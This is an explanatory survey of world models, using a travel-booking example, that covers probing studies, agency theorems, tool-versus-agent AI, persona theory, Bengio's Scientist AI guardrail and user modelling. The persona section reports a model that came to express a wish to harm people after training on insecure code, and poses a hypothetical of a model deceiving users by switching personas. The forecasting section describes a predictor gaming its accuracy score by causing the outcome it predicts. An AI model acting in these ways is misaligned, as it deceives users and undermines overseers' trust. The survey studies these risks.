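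**Text world models** predict in words or code. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines one as a function that takes a state and a candidate action and returns text describing what follows, such as a web page, an error message or a user's reply. The same language model can act as a chatbot when a user asks "which flight should I book?" and as a text world model when asked "what will the page show if I click Book?"

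The table shows what each kind of model might predict after the order for ten seats.

| Definition | Example of a prediction | Must it depend on the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | High fare with probability 0.9; cost $2,000 | Yes |
| Video generation | An image of tomorrow's search results | Only in some versions |
| Latent prediction | A list of numbers that summarises supply and demand | Yes, when used for planning |
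| Text | "The fare is now $300" | Yes |

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* cites a study in which text models predicted single steps with about 99% accuracy in structured environments such as simulated households. But errors accumulate over a long plan. If they were independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step would predict 50 steps in a row correctly only about 61% of the time.

### Renderers, simulators and planners

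In June 2026, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li proposed another way to sort these systems in World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models*. She classifies them by which part of the loop of states, observations and actions they output.

- A **renderer** outputs observations, usually images for people to look at. Li gives the example of a generated drone shot of a city whose buildings look flawless from above but fall apart if someone tries to drive between them.
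- A **simulator** outputs states, such as the shapes, positions and movements of objects, in a form that other programs can calculate with.
- A **planner** takes an observation and a goal and outputs actions.

For the travel company, a renderer would draw tomorrow's search page, a simulator would list tomorrow's fares and remaining seats, and a planner would output "book the 10 a.m. flight".

Li considers simulators the most important of the three, because both images and the consequences of actions can be derived from an accurate state. Her company, World Labs, also sells one, Marble, which generates three-dimensional scenes, including solid surfaces that a physics program can use. The Shanghai team points out that such surfaces are not a complete learned model of how objects move, so Marble is only partly a simulator by Li's own description.

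The planner differs from the other things called world models because it is an agent's policy. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* likewise calls it a "decision model" that chooses among futures a simulator has predicted.

Li includes planners because rendering a cup, predicting what happens when somebody pushes it, and planning how to pick it up all draw on much the same knowledge. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues make a similar case for keeping models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements within the broader idea of world modelling. They add, though, that relying on these models alone often limits prediction over long periods.

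Shared knowledge is a reason to expect a world model inside a good planner, and the next section examines a theorem to that effect. Still, not every planner is a world model. The earlier rule "book when low, wait when high" is a planner in Li's sense, but many different tables of probabilities would justify it, so nobody could work out tomorrow's fares from it. A planner should therefore count as a world model only if it also produces predictions, or if researchers can find predictions inside it. A planner becomes a working agent when other software carries out its choices.

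Some systems do more than one job. The Shanghai team describes NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 as a renderer when it generates video and sound, a simulator when it predicts the result of an action, and a planner when it outputs actions together with their expected visual consequences. A single label would be misleading because the system's role depends on the mode it runs in.

### A stricter test

The Shanghai team's main objection to Li's division is that it sorts systems by output. One internal model could produce images, states or actions on request, and the division doesn't specify what that internal model must be like. The team would reserve the term "world model" for systems that meet three conditions:

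1. They maintain an internal representation of state.
2. They model how that state changes over time and, where relevant, in response to interventions.
3. They generate testable predictions.

The fare predictor qualifies as a world model because it has a state (low or high), probabilities of change that depend on orders, and forecasts that anyone can check the next day. The booking rule doesn't qualify because it predicts nothing. A model of an entire society would not qualify just by being huge or ambitious, and a language model doesn't qualify just by being large or trained on a lot of text.

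The words "where relevant" make the test looser than the reinforcement learning definition. GraphCast, a weather forecasting model, predicts the atmosphere without taking actions as input, because no agent is controlling the weather. The Shanghai team classes it as a scientific simulator but not as an "agentic world model", because it doesn't choose interventions.

The test also fits poorly with the paper's earlier formal definition, which describes a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes, built with finite computing power. The definition also requires that the model be able to handle every kind of sensory data. Ha and Schmidhuber's network worked only with game images, so it would meet the three conditions but fail this requirement. The three conditions are more useful because a researcher can check them for one system and one task.

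For a language model, the condition about internal state is the hardest to check, because a fluent forecast could come from either a representation of the situation or a large collection of associations between phrases.

### Board games

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes two criteria for a learned world model. A network contains a world model if a simple function can translate its internal activity into a simplified state of the world. It has learned that model if an equally simple function could not read the same state directly from the input. In the paper's example, a robot vacuum cleaner receives camera images, and a simple function can recover its position on a floor plan from its network's activity. If the camera had printed the position in the corner of each image, recovering it from the network would be little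 evidence of a learned model.

These criteria do not depend on actions or accuracy. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see no point in saying that it has a model of the game. They also note that what Ha and Schmidhuber called a world model does not necessarily contain one in this sense. A system can therefore meet the reinforcement learning definition but not this one, or the reverse.

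The best-known experiments use Othello, a game on an 8-by-8 board in which players trap and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves to predict a legal next move, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes, small programs like those in the grid experiments described earlier, to recover the state of the board from the model's internal activity.

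*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later repeated the experiment with seven language models trained on the game. It found that the models represented the board in similar ways, and it matched those representations to the board with up to 99% accuracy without using labelled examples. But a probe's results can depend on how the researcher describes the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) got different results when the board was described by colour than when it was described relative to the player whose turn it was.

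### A street map with impossible streets

Another approach looks for contradictions in the network's output instead of examining its internal activity. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) first show why legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. They imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

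They therefore propose two tests. *Compression* checks whether a model treats two sequences alike when they lead to the same state. For example, if two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, the same onward routes should be open to both. *Distinction* checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal from one state but not from another.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to models trained on turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one model on each of three sets of trips built from taxi records: shortest routes, shortest routes with some variation to imitate traffic, and random walks. The table shows the share of cases each model passed on the usual tests and the new ones, and the share of its trips that were valid when random detours replaced 10% of its turns.

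| Training data | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid trips with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Varied shortest routes | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. The shortest-route model found the true shortest path on 97% of its trips. But when Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by a model's directions, it had streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. This happened even with the random-walk model. To check that occasional errors hadn't caused this, they added errors to correct directions at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real map of Manhattan.

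Efficient routes rarely include wrong turns, while random walks include them all the time. The model trained on random walks coped with detours until they became very frequent, and 74% of its trips were still valid when detours replaced three-quarters of its turns. An imperfect map was good enough for most of the trips, and the variety of the training data seems to have mattered more than the efficiency of the routes.

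Ordinary language models also had mixed results on small seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but treated equivalent sets of clues consistently in only 21% of cases. Vafa and colleagues write that no model scored above 40% on this measure, but their results include a score of 53% for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current models.

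### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a model does when it learns something new from a few examples. A physicist who understands the laws of gravity can use them to solve problems other than predicting orbits. A model that has learned the same laws should also solve such problems easily.

Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect fit. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of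 solar systems, and three of the five didn't contain the distance. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. The same search found the correct law when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method did not cause the wrong formulas.

In the same paper, Vafa, Chang and colleagues also tested models on Othello. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained models on a few labelled games, and checked whether the models gave the same label to different sequences of moves that reached the same board. Earlier training on Othello didn't help a transformer, which scored 0.703 with it and 0.708 without it, but it raised the score of an older kind of network from 0.228 to 0.632. The models also tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves, which suggests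 that they tracked only as much of the board as they needed to predict a legal move.

This doesn't contradict Yuan and Søgaard's 99% result, because a model can hold information about the board without relying on it when it learns something else. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) applies both kinds of evidence to models trained to write plans, combining probes with the probabilities the models assign to valid and invalid actions.

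### Kepler's curves and Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to how the earlier experiment presented the data. The experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the model had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins were close together. It learned this only roughly, and it could hardly calculate gravity without accurate distances.

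Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added some noise during training so that the model would learn to correct its errors. They then varied how many past positions the model could see:

| Positions visible | How well probes recovered forces (R²) | How well probes recovered the shape of the orbit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

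Given 100 positions of a planet, the model represented the orbit as an ellipse, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. Given two, it represented forces, as Newton did. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and, from the difference between them, its velocity.

The Kepler-like model predicted more accurately because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the model with the lowest error would reject the one that represented forces. Liu and colleagues conclude that a world model must capture the mechanism behind the data as well as make predictions.

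That is a higher standard than the Shanghai team's. A model that tracks an ellipse has an internal state, predicts how a planet moves along the ellipse, and can be checked against later positions. The difference between the two models would matter if, for example, a passing rocket pushed the planet onto a new orbit. A model that fitted one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one for a long time, while a model that used only the last two could adjust almost immediately. The training data contains no such event, so it doesn't favour the model that could handle one. Liu and colleagues only speculate that this model would perform better in unfamiliar situations. Their evidence that the model represents forces also comes from probes, which leaves open whether it would use those forces to learn a new task, as Vafa, Chang and colleagues required.

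### Keeping a world consistent

Most of these tests use a world with fixed rules that the researcher already knows. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed, because language models can represent game boards and geographical coordinates but often react to the latest input and fail to track a situation through several steps.

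*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight models on less tidy worlds. In one part of the test, models had to turn the events of a continuing story into correct changes to a record of the world, while respecting causes, timing and simultaneous events. In the other, they had to predict developments from partial information and act towards a goal. Scores fell steadily as the worlds provided less ready-made structure, and every model was weakest at checking causal relations.

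Chen and colleagues also found that getting individual changes right didn't guarantee a coherent sequence of events. A text world model could correctly predict that the fare rises after the tour group's order and then, two steps later, predict that one of the ten seats the group has already bought is still available to Dana.

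## Whether a predictor can be kept from being an agent

One claim about prediction and agency is that a capable agent must contain a world model. Another is that a good predictor will become an agent, or that somebody will turn it into one. Proving the first claim would not show that a predictor must become an agent, so the second needs its own evidence.

### The good regulator theorem

A regulator keeps an outcome steady while its surroundings change. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, give the example of a hunter who has to hit a passing pheasant whatever the wind, light and angle of flight. They measure a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcome, a number that rises as the outcome varies more and is zero if it is always the same.

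The travel company would be a regulator if it promised customers a fixed price of $300. It would add a $100 fee when the airline's fare is $200 and nothing when the fare is $300. Customers would always pay the same price, so the entropy of that price would be zero.

The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that in one state of the system, a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Favouring one of the outcomes more would lower the entropy, so this regulator is not the best possible.
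2. In a best possible regulator, all the actions it might take in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome.
3. It can drop all but one of those actions without changing any outcome. This leaves a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state.

Conant and Ashby call such a rule a model of the system, because the regulator's actions correspond to the system's states. The company's rule for fees is a model by this definition, but it isn't a world model in the reinforcement learning sense, because it doesn't forecast tomorrow's fare.

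Under the theorem, a rule can count as a model of the fares without distinguishing one fare from another. Suppose the airline also sells vouchers that cost $300 whatever the fare. The rule "Always use a voucher" also gives an entropy of zero, so it qualifies. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dismiss the theorem partly because a rule that assigns the same action to every state contains no information about the system.

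The theorem also proves less than its title claims. If the company tossed a coin on low-fare days to choose between a voucher and the fee, it would still regulate the price perfectly, but the fare would not determine its action. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, and call those regulators unnecessarily complex. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, writes that Conant and Ashby's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper.

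Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle. Under this principle, a controller that perfectly cancels a certain class of disturbances must contain a working copy of whatever generates them, provided several technical conditions hold (*The Algorithmic Regulator*, 2025). Thobani objects in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) that both results define "internal model" so broadly that the term covers systems that don't use one.

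Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that holds for every good regulator. To count as good, a regulator and its environment need only stay within acceptable limits indefinitely from some set of starting conditions, as when a thermostat keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C. An observer can then interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently with each sensor reading. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on the observer's choice of limits. Virgo and colleagues describe this interpretation as a stance, in Dennett's sense, towards the system.

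### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues assume that an agent can achieve many different goals, which is much more than keeping one outcome steady. In return they get a world model in the strict sense, an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s' | s, a) with a limit on its error. They assume the following:

- **Environment.** It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state.
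- **Goals.** A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach a low fare, then a high fare the next day", or a choice between several sequences. The largest number of subgoals in a sequence is the goal's depth, n.
- **Agent.** It always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy, where δ is its failure rate.

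They assume nothing about how the agent learned or whether it plans.

Suppose an observer wants to know how likely a low fare is to stay low overnight if the company books nothing. In the invented table from the first section the probability is 0.7, but the observer has only a booking agent that pursues whatever goal it receives. The observer can find the probability through a series of bets:

1. The observer sets a goal that the agent can achieve in two ways. Over ten nights that begin with a low fare and no booking, the fare must either stay low at most r times or stay low more than r times.
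2. The agent has to commit itself with its first action, for example by booking one seat to bet on "at most r" and booking nothing to bet on "more than r".
3. The observer repeats this for each value of r and notes where the agent switches from one bet to the other.

If the probability is 0.7, then over ten nights the fare will stay low six times or fewer with a probability of 0.35, and seven times or fewer with a probability of 0.62. The best agent therefore bets on "more than r" when r is 6 and on "at most r" when r is 7. This switch shows that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 nights, the range shrinks to between about 0.694 and 0.704. The observer doesn't need to wait for the nights to pass, because the agent's first action reveals its bet. Repeating the procedure for every state and action recovers the whole table.

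Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues prove a limit on the error of the recovered probability P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a true probability of 0.7, the formula gives these limits:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that achieves very long goals only a tenth as often as the best policy must therefore contain accurate probabilities. Rare events are an exception. An error of 0.02 hardly matters for a probability of 0.7, but it could make an event with a probability of 0.01 look three times as likely as it is.

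The formula gives no limit when n is 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method would do better for an agent that is good only at immediate goals. Such an agent needs to know only that booking nothing gives the best chance of a low fare tomorrow. It would make the same choice whether the chances for its three actions were 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 or 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so we cannot tell from its choices which figures are right.

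Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random. For the latter, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between "at most r" and "more than r" would win half the bets, and so at least half as many as the best agent, without knowing anything about fares.

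The theorem shows that a sufficiently general agent's choices contain the information in a world model. It does not show that the agent uses this information to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, or settle how to build an agent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, then investigates both keeping a language world model separate from the agent and combining the two. But if every sufficiently general agent contains a world model, training such an agent already produces one, so the case for a separate model has to rest on practical benefits, such as cheaper practice or easier inspection.

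### Adding a wrapper to a predictor

These theorems don't imply the converse, that a system with a world model must be an agent. But it takes very little code to make such a system part of an agent. Suppose a predictor estimates the chance that each of three actions will get Dana to Seattle on Friday for under $300.

| Action | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| Wait for a cheaper direct flight | 0.2 |
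| Join the waiting list for a full flight | 0.6 |
| Book a connection through Portland now | 0.7 |

The predictor only prints these numbers. A programmer now adds a short wrapper that finds the highest number and sends the corresponding command to the airline. The predictor is unchanged, but the whole system now pursues a goal. If the airline released more seats and the predicted chance for the waiting list rose to 0.9, the system would join the list instead. It adapts to what its actions do, as Kenton and colleagues' test requires of an agent.

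The goal comes from the wrapper and the query it sends to the predictor. If the programmer replaced "highest" with "lowest", the same predictor would help keep Dana at home.

The example makes the wrapper look easier to write than it often is, because somebody has already listed the three actions. Ten steps with twenty options each give about ten trillion possible plans, so a useful wrapper also has to find promising ones. When it searches through many plans, the highest rating may be a mistake. If each of 100 bad plans independently had a 1% chance of wrongly receiving a rating of 0.9, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them beat the connection through Portland.

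Some newer systems need even less of a wrapper, because the model outputs an action along with its forecast and the wrapper only has to execute the action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that video generators and "world-action models" have blurred the boundaries between predicting the world, simulating interactions and generating actions.

### Tool AI and agent AI

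People were arguing about this kind of wrapper well before language models could take actions such as booking flights. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for overlooking what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. In his account, a tool and an agent can both calculate which action would best serve a goal, but the agent then performs the action, while the tool reports it to a person along with the alternatives.

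The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that companies would turn tools into agents. A company that waits for a person to approve each step is slower and pays more than a competitor that lets its software act without approval, so it has a strong incentive to do the same. He also expected agents to become more capable than tools, because an agent can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

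Karnofsky was mainly describing what developers could build, while Gwern was describing what competition would reward, so both could be right. Gwern's forecast about incentives has held up well, since companies now sell agents that make bookings and payments and write code. Karnofsky's safeguard depends on people checking the tool's advice before following it, and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that such checks often fail.

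The dispute also depends on what one counts as part of the system. Google Maps cannot drive, but together with a driver who obeys every instruction it forms a system that reaches destinations. A self-driving car can follow the same route with no person involved, though the route calculation may be identical. Each description is accurate, but a safety assessment should treat whatever carries out the output as part of the system. Testing Dana's predictor alone, for example, would miss a wrapper that picked the lowest number.

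### Language models as simulators

The boundary between predictor and agent is harder to draw for a language model, because it can predict what an agent will write. The predictor in Dana's example needs a wrapper to choose among its forecasts, but a language model that continues a travel agent's transcript may output the booking command directly. A scaffold that runs the command then turns the prediction into an action.

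*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, argues that a model trained only to predict text is a simulator. It applies learned rules for how text continues, much as the laws of physics determine how the world continues. The characters in a particular text may have goals that the simulator lacks. The argument rests mainly on the training method, which rewards a model for predicting every writer accurately and not for achieving what any of them wants.

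In 2025, proponents of simulator theory compared the most compact descriptions of agents, tools and simulators. They described an agent by the outcomes it brings about, a tool by what it allows a user to do, and a simulator by the process it imitates.

Suppose 30% of grandmasters find the winning move in a chess position and 70% make a tempting mistake. A network trained to imitate grandmasters should usually make the mistake, while one trained by reinforcement learning to win should find the winning move. Both appear to be trying to win, but only the second gets better results than the grandmasters. The 2025 proponents argued that language models become more like this second network when developers train them further with rewards. They offered definitions and thought experiments but did not measure how far the change has gone.

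Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, collect experimental evidence for a related view. They work at Anthropic, and their proposal is that a language model learns to simulate many personas from its original training text, and that later training selects and refines one called the Assistant. People who use a chatbot are then mostly dealing with this character. Their evidence is of three kinds:

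- **Unexpected effects of training.** Researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, this broader change did not occur. Writing insecure code on request suggests an obedient character, while writing it unasked suggests a malicious or careless one.
- **Humanlike behaviour.** A Claude model that was running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The likeliest explanation is that it drew on human characters in its training text.
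- **Internal activity.** In GPT-4o, researchers found a feature that controls the wish to do harm in models trained on bad examples. The same feature is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters.

Marks and colleagues also report evidence against the view that the finished model is still a pure predictor. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant solving a probability problem, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred. Before its later training, the same model typically gave each result a probability of around 50%.

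A neutral simulator of coin tosses would not do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, or that the model itself may have acquired preferences. The possibilities they consider range from a model that is like an operating system, where all agency belongs to the personas it runs, to a model that is an alien agent only playing the part of the Assistant.

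Studying the Assistant alone might not reveal whether the whole system is deceptive. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The system would then deceive its user, even though neither character would be lying.

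The persona selection model is useful for predicting the side effects of training, but it is hard to refute. Marks and colleagues suggest that Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicts itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8 because it is trying to portray a consistent character and failing. That may be right, but the same explanation could cover almost any behaviour that does not fit a persona. Marks and colleagues also say that their evidence does not settle where the agency in an AI assistant lies.

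### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no goals. It would help people do research, and it could also act as a guardrail on agents that other developers build.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the design and give a formal argument for its safety. The design has three stages:

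1. **Preparing the data.** Software rewrites most text as a record of who said what. A review that reads "this airline never cancels flights" becomes "a reviewer wrote that this airline never cancels flights". Whether the airline really never cancels becomes a separate statement with an unknown truth value.
2. **Training the Predictor.** The Predictor learns to give the probability that a statement is true, given the data. The data is fixed, and training never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence-invariance*.
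3. **Releasing answers.** A scaffold of ordinary code puts questions to the Predictor and decides what to release. It also asks the Predictor how likely each answer or action is to cause specified harms, and withholds anything above a threshold.

The rewriting in the first stage is meant to let the Predictor make predictions about agents without adopting their personas. A model that continues a threatening email has to produce threats, whereas the Predictor would use the email as evidence about its writer.

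The threshold limits how much an answer can raise the log-odds of harm compared with giving no answer. Suppose the probability of a harm is 0.001 if the system gives no answer and 0.01 if it answers. Answering raises the odds from 1 in 999 to 1 in 99, a factor of about 10, and the natural logarithm of that factor is about 2.3. With a threshold of 1, the scaffold would withhold the answer.

Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability of this is at most C × R. R is the highest share of dangerous Predictors found in any group of possible Predictors with the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

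Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger on many related questions in a coordinated way, and random errors would rarely produce that pattern. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that favours harmful results. Nobody has measured either quantity for a working system. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting software must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it.

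### Predictions that change the outcome

One objection is that a predictor affects the world as soon as people read its forecasts. Suppose the travel company publishes the chance that a low fare will rise tomorrow. If the forecast is below 50%, nobody books. If it is 50% or higher, customers buy ten seats. In the earlier table of fares, the chance of a rise is 30% with no bookings and 90% with ten, so a forecast of either 30% or 90% would be correct.

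A system rewarded for accuracy after publication would have a reason to prefer the 90% forecast. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for a rise and 0 for no rise, so lower scores are better. It averages 0.21 for the 30% forecast and 0.09 for the 90% forecast. The system could improve its score by causing a rush, even though its only goal was to predict well.

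Bengio and colleagues reply that consequence-invariance removes this incentive. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, so no later result can reward it for having caused a rush. Developers may add records of what happened after publication only to the data for a later training run, and they are not allowed to choose between versions of the Predictor by how accurate their forecasts were after release.

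To handle the two correct forecasts, the scaffold queries the Predictor about publishing each one as a separate action. The Predictor would give a 0.3 chance of a rise if the company publishes 30% and a 0.9 chance if it publishes 90%. Both answers are well defined, and the scaffold then chooses between the forecasts by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the safer one. In other cases, no forecast would be accurate once published, and the scaffold picks one that comes close.

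The reply deals with the Predictor's incentive, but the choice between forecasts still determines whether customers rush to buy. In this design the scaffold makes that choice by a rule an auditor can read, which is better than having the rule hidden in the model's weights. The restriction on choosing between versions of the Predictor may be harder to keep. Companies normally replace products that work badly and keep those their customers like. A company that did this with successive Predictors would be selecting them for their effects.

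### Users who add the wrapper

The other objection follows from Dana's example. However carefully developers train a predictor to have no goals, a user can add a few lines of code that act on whichever option it scores highest.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the Predictor inside an agentic system, and they exclude human misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds from their argument. They aim to ensure that any agency comes from code that people wrote and can inspect, with the Predictor checking each proposed action for harm. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which an agentic scaffold might propose installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. It adds independent verification and operational controls to the Predictor's forecasts.

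For Dana's trip, the scaffold would contain the instruction to find the action most likely to succeed, and the guardrail would have to approve that action before it reached the airline. The company could read and change this instruction, which it cannot do with a goal that a language model picked up during training.

But the protection depends on the guardrail's accuracy. A wrapper that searches through many plans tends to find ones whose chance of success the predictor has overestimated, and it may likewise find ones whose danger the predictor has underestimated. Bengio and colleagues leave for future work the problem of questions designed to mislead the Predictor, but an intensive search could produce misleading questions without anyone intending it.

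The design is more convincing about the predictor itself than about the product built around it. A predictor can probably remain a non-agent if its training never rewards it for its effects, though this still needs testing on a real system. Whoever controls the scaffold decides whether the product remains a non-agent. Gwern's argument about competition applies here too, because a rival with a copy of the Predictor could remove the guardrail and keep the line of code that picks the highest number.

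## How a system builds a model of its user

The travel company's profile of Dana is a user model written as a short list of likes and dislikes. A user model can also be a list of learned numbers, a change to a language model's weights, or an unintended pattern in its internal activity. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, describe personalisation by adding one term to a formula. A language model normally gives the probability of the next word w_t from the words before it, p(w_t | w_<t), while a personalised model also uses a term U for the user, giving p(w_t | w_<t, U). User modelling methods differ in what U consists of and whether the user can read it.

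### From a form to a set of weights

The simplest method is a **stated profile**. Dana ticks "aisle seat" and "no early departures" on a form, and the scaffold copies her answers into the text sent to the model. She can read the profile and correct it. But it covers only the questions the company thought to ask, and it goes out of date unless she updates it.

A system can instead store **memories** of earlier conversations and bookings and look up the relevant ones. Shah (2026), in *SimGuide*, tested a typical version:

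1. A small program turns each stored decision into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. It does the same to the new request.
3. The system picks the five decisions whose lists are closest to the request's.
4. The scaffold adds those five to the prompt.

If Dana is going to Chicago to meet a client and asks for a hotel, the search may return the cheap one she chose there for a family holiday. The memory is accurate and similar to the request, but it relates to her family life rather than her work.

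A **preference vector** is a list of numbers learned from a person's choices. Suppose Dana's vector has two numbers, −0.02 for each dollar of the fare and −1.5 for a departure before 8 a.m. The 6 a.m. flight for $240 scores −4.8 − 1.5 = −6.3, and the 10 a.m. flight for $280 scores −5.6. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−0.7)), converts the difference of 0.7 into a probability of about 67% that she will choose the later flight. After each real choice, the system adjusts the numbers to make that choice more probable.

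Real vectors are longer, and their numbers usually have no labels. Google Research's *USER-LLM* compresses a person's past interactions into such vectors and feeds them to a language model, which takes less computation than having the model process the whole history. *Learning Pluralistic User Preferences through Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuned Summaries* (2025) warns that compressing text into a single vector can reduce performance, and favours summaries in ordinary language. Dana could also check a written summary, unlike a column of unlabelled numbers.

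**Fine-tuning** on one person's data stores the user model in the weights. Developers usually train a small add-on called an adapter and leave the original model unchanged. Shah compared ten adapters, one for each of ten invented users, with three shared adapters for work, family and health. A classifier chose which shared adapter to use and was right 72% of the time. The model scored 0.092 without an adapter, 0.279 with personal adapters and 0.306 with shared ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely its wording matched a reference answer. The personal adapters may have scored lower than the shared ones because one person supplies too little training data. The score measures only wording, so it doesn't show whether either kind of adapter produced plans that suited the user better.

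### Three vegetarian meals

When a person hasn't stated a preference, the system has to infer it from behaviour. Suppose 8% of the company's travellers are vegetarian. Vegetarians order the vegetarian meal with a probability of 0.95, and other travellers order it with a probability of 0.25, perhaps because they like it better than the chicken. Dana's account shows three such orders in a row. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is vegetarian is

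(0.08 × 0.95³) / (0.08 × 0.95³ + 0.92 × 0.25³) ≈ 0.83

Each order multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.25 = 3.8, so the estimate goes from 0.08 to 0.25, then 0.56, then 0.83.

If Dana ordered all three meals for a vegetarian colleague whose flights she books, the orders are no evidence about her own diet, and the estimate should have stayed at 0.08. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the assumption that whoever orders a meal also eats it.

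A more careful model would allow for a guest. If it assigns a 20% chance that all the meals were for one vegetarian guest, who orders them as reliably as any other vegetarian, the estimated probability that Dana is vegetarian falls from 0.83 to about 0.29. However many more orders arrived, the estimate would never rise much above 0.30, because a regular guest explains them as well as a vegetarian Dana does. The name on the ticket would show whether the meals were for Dana or a guest.

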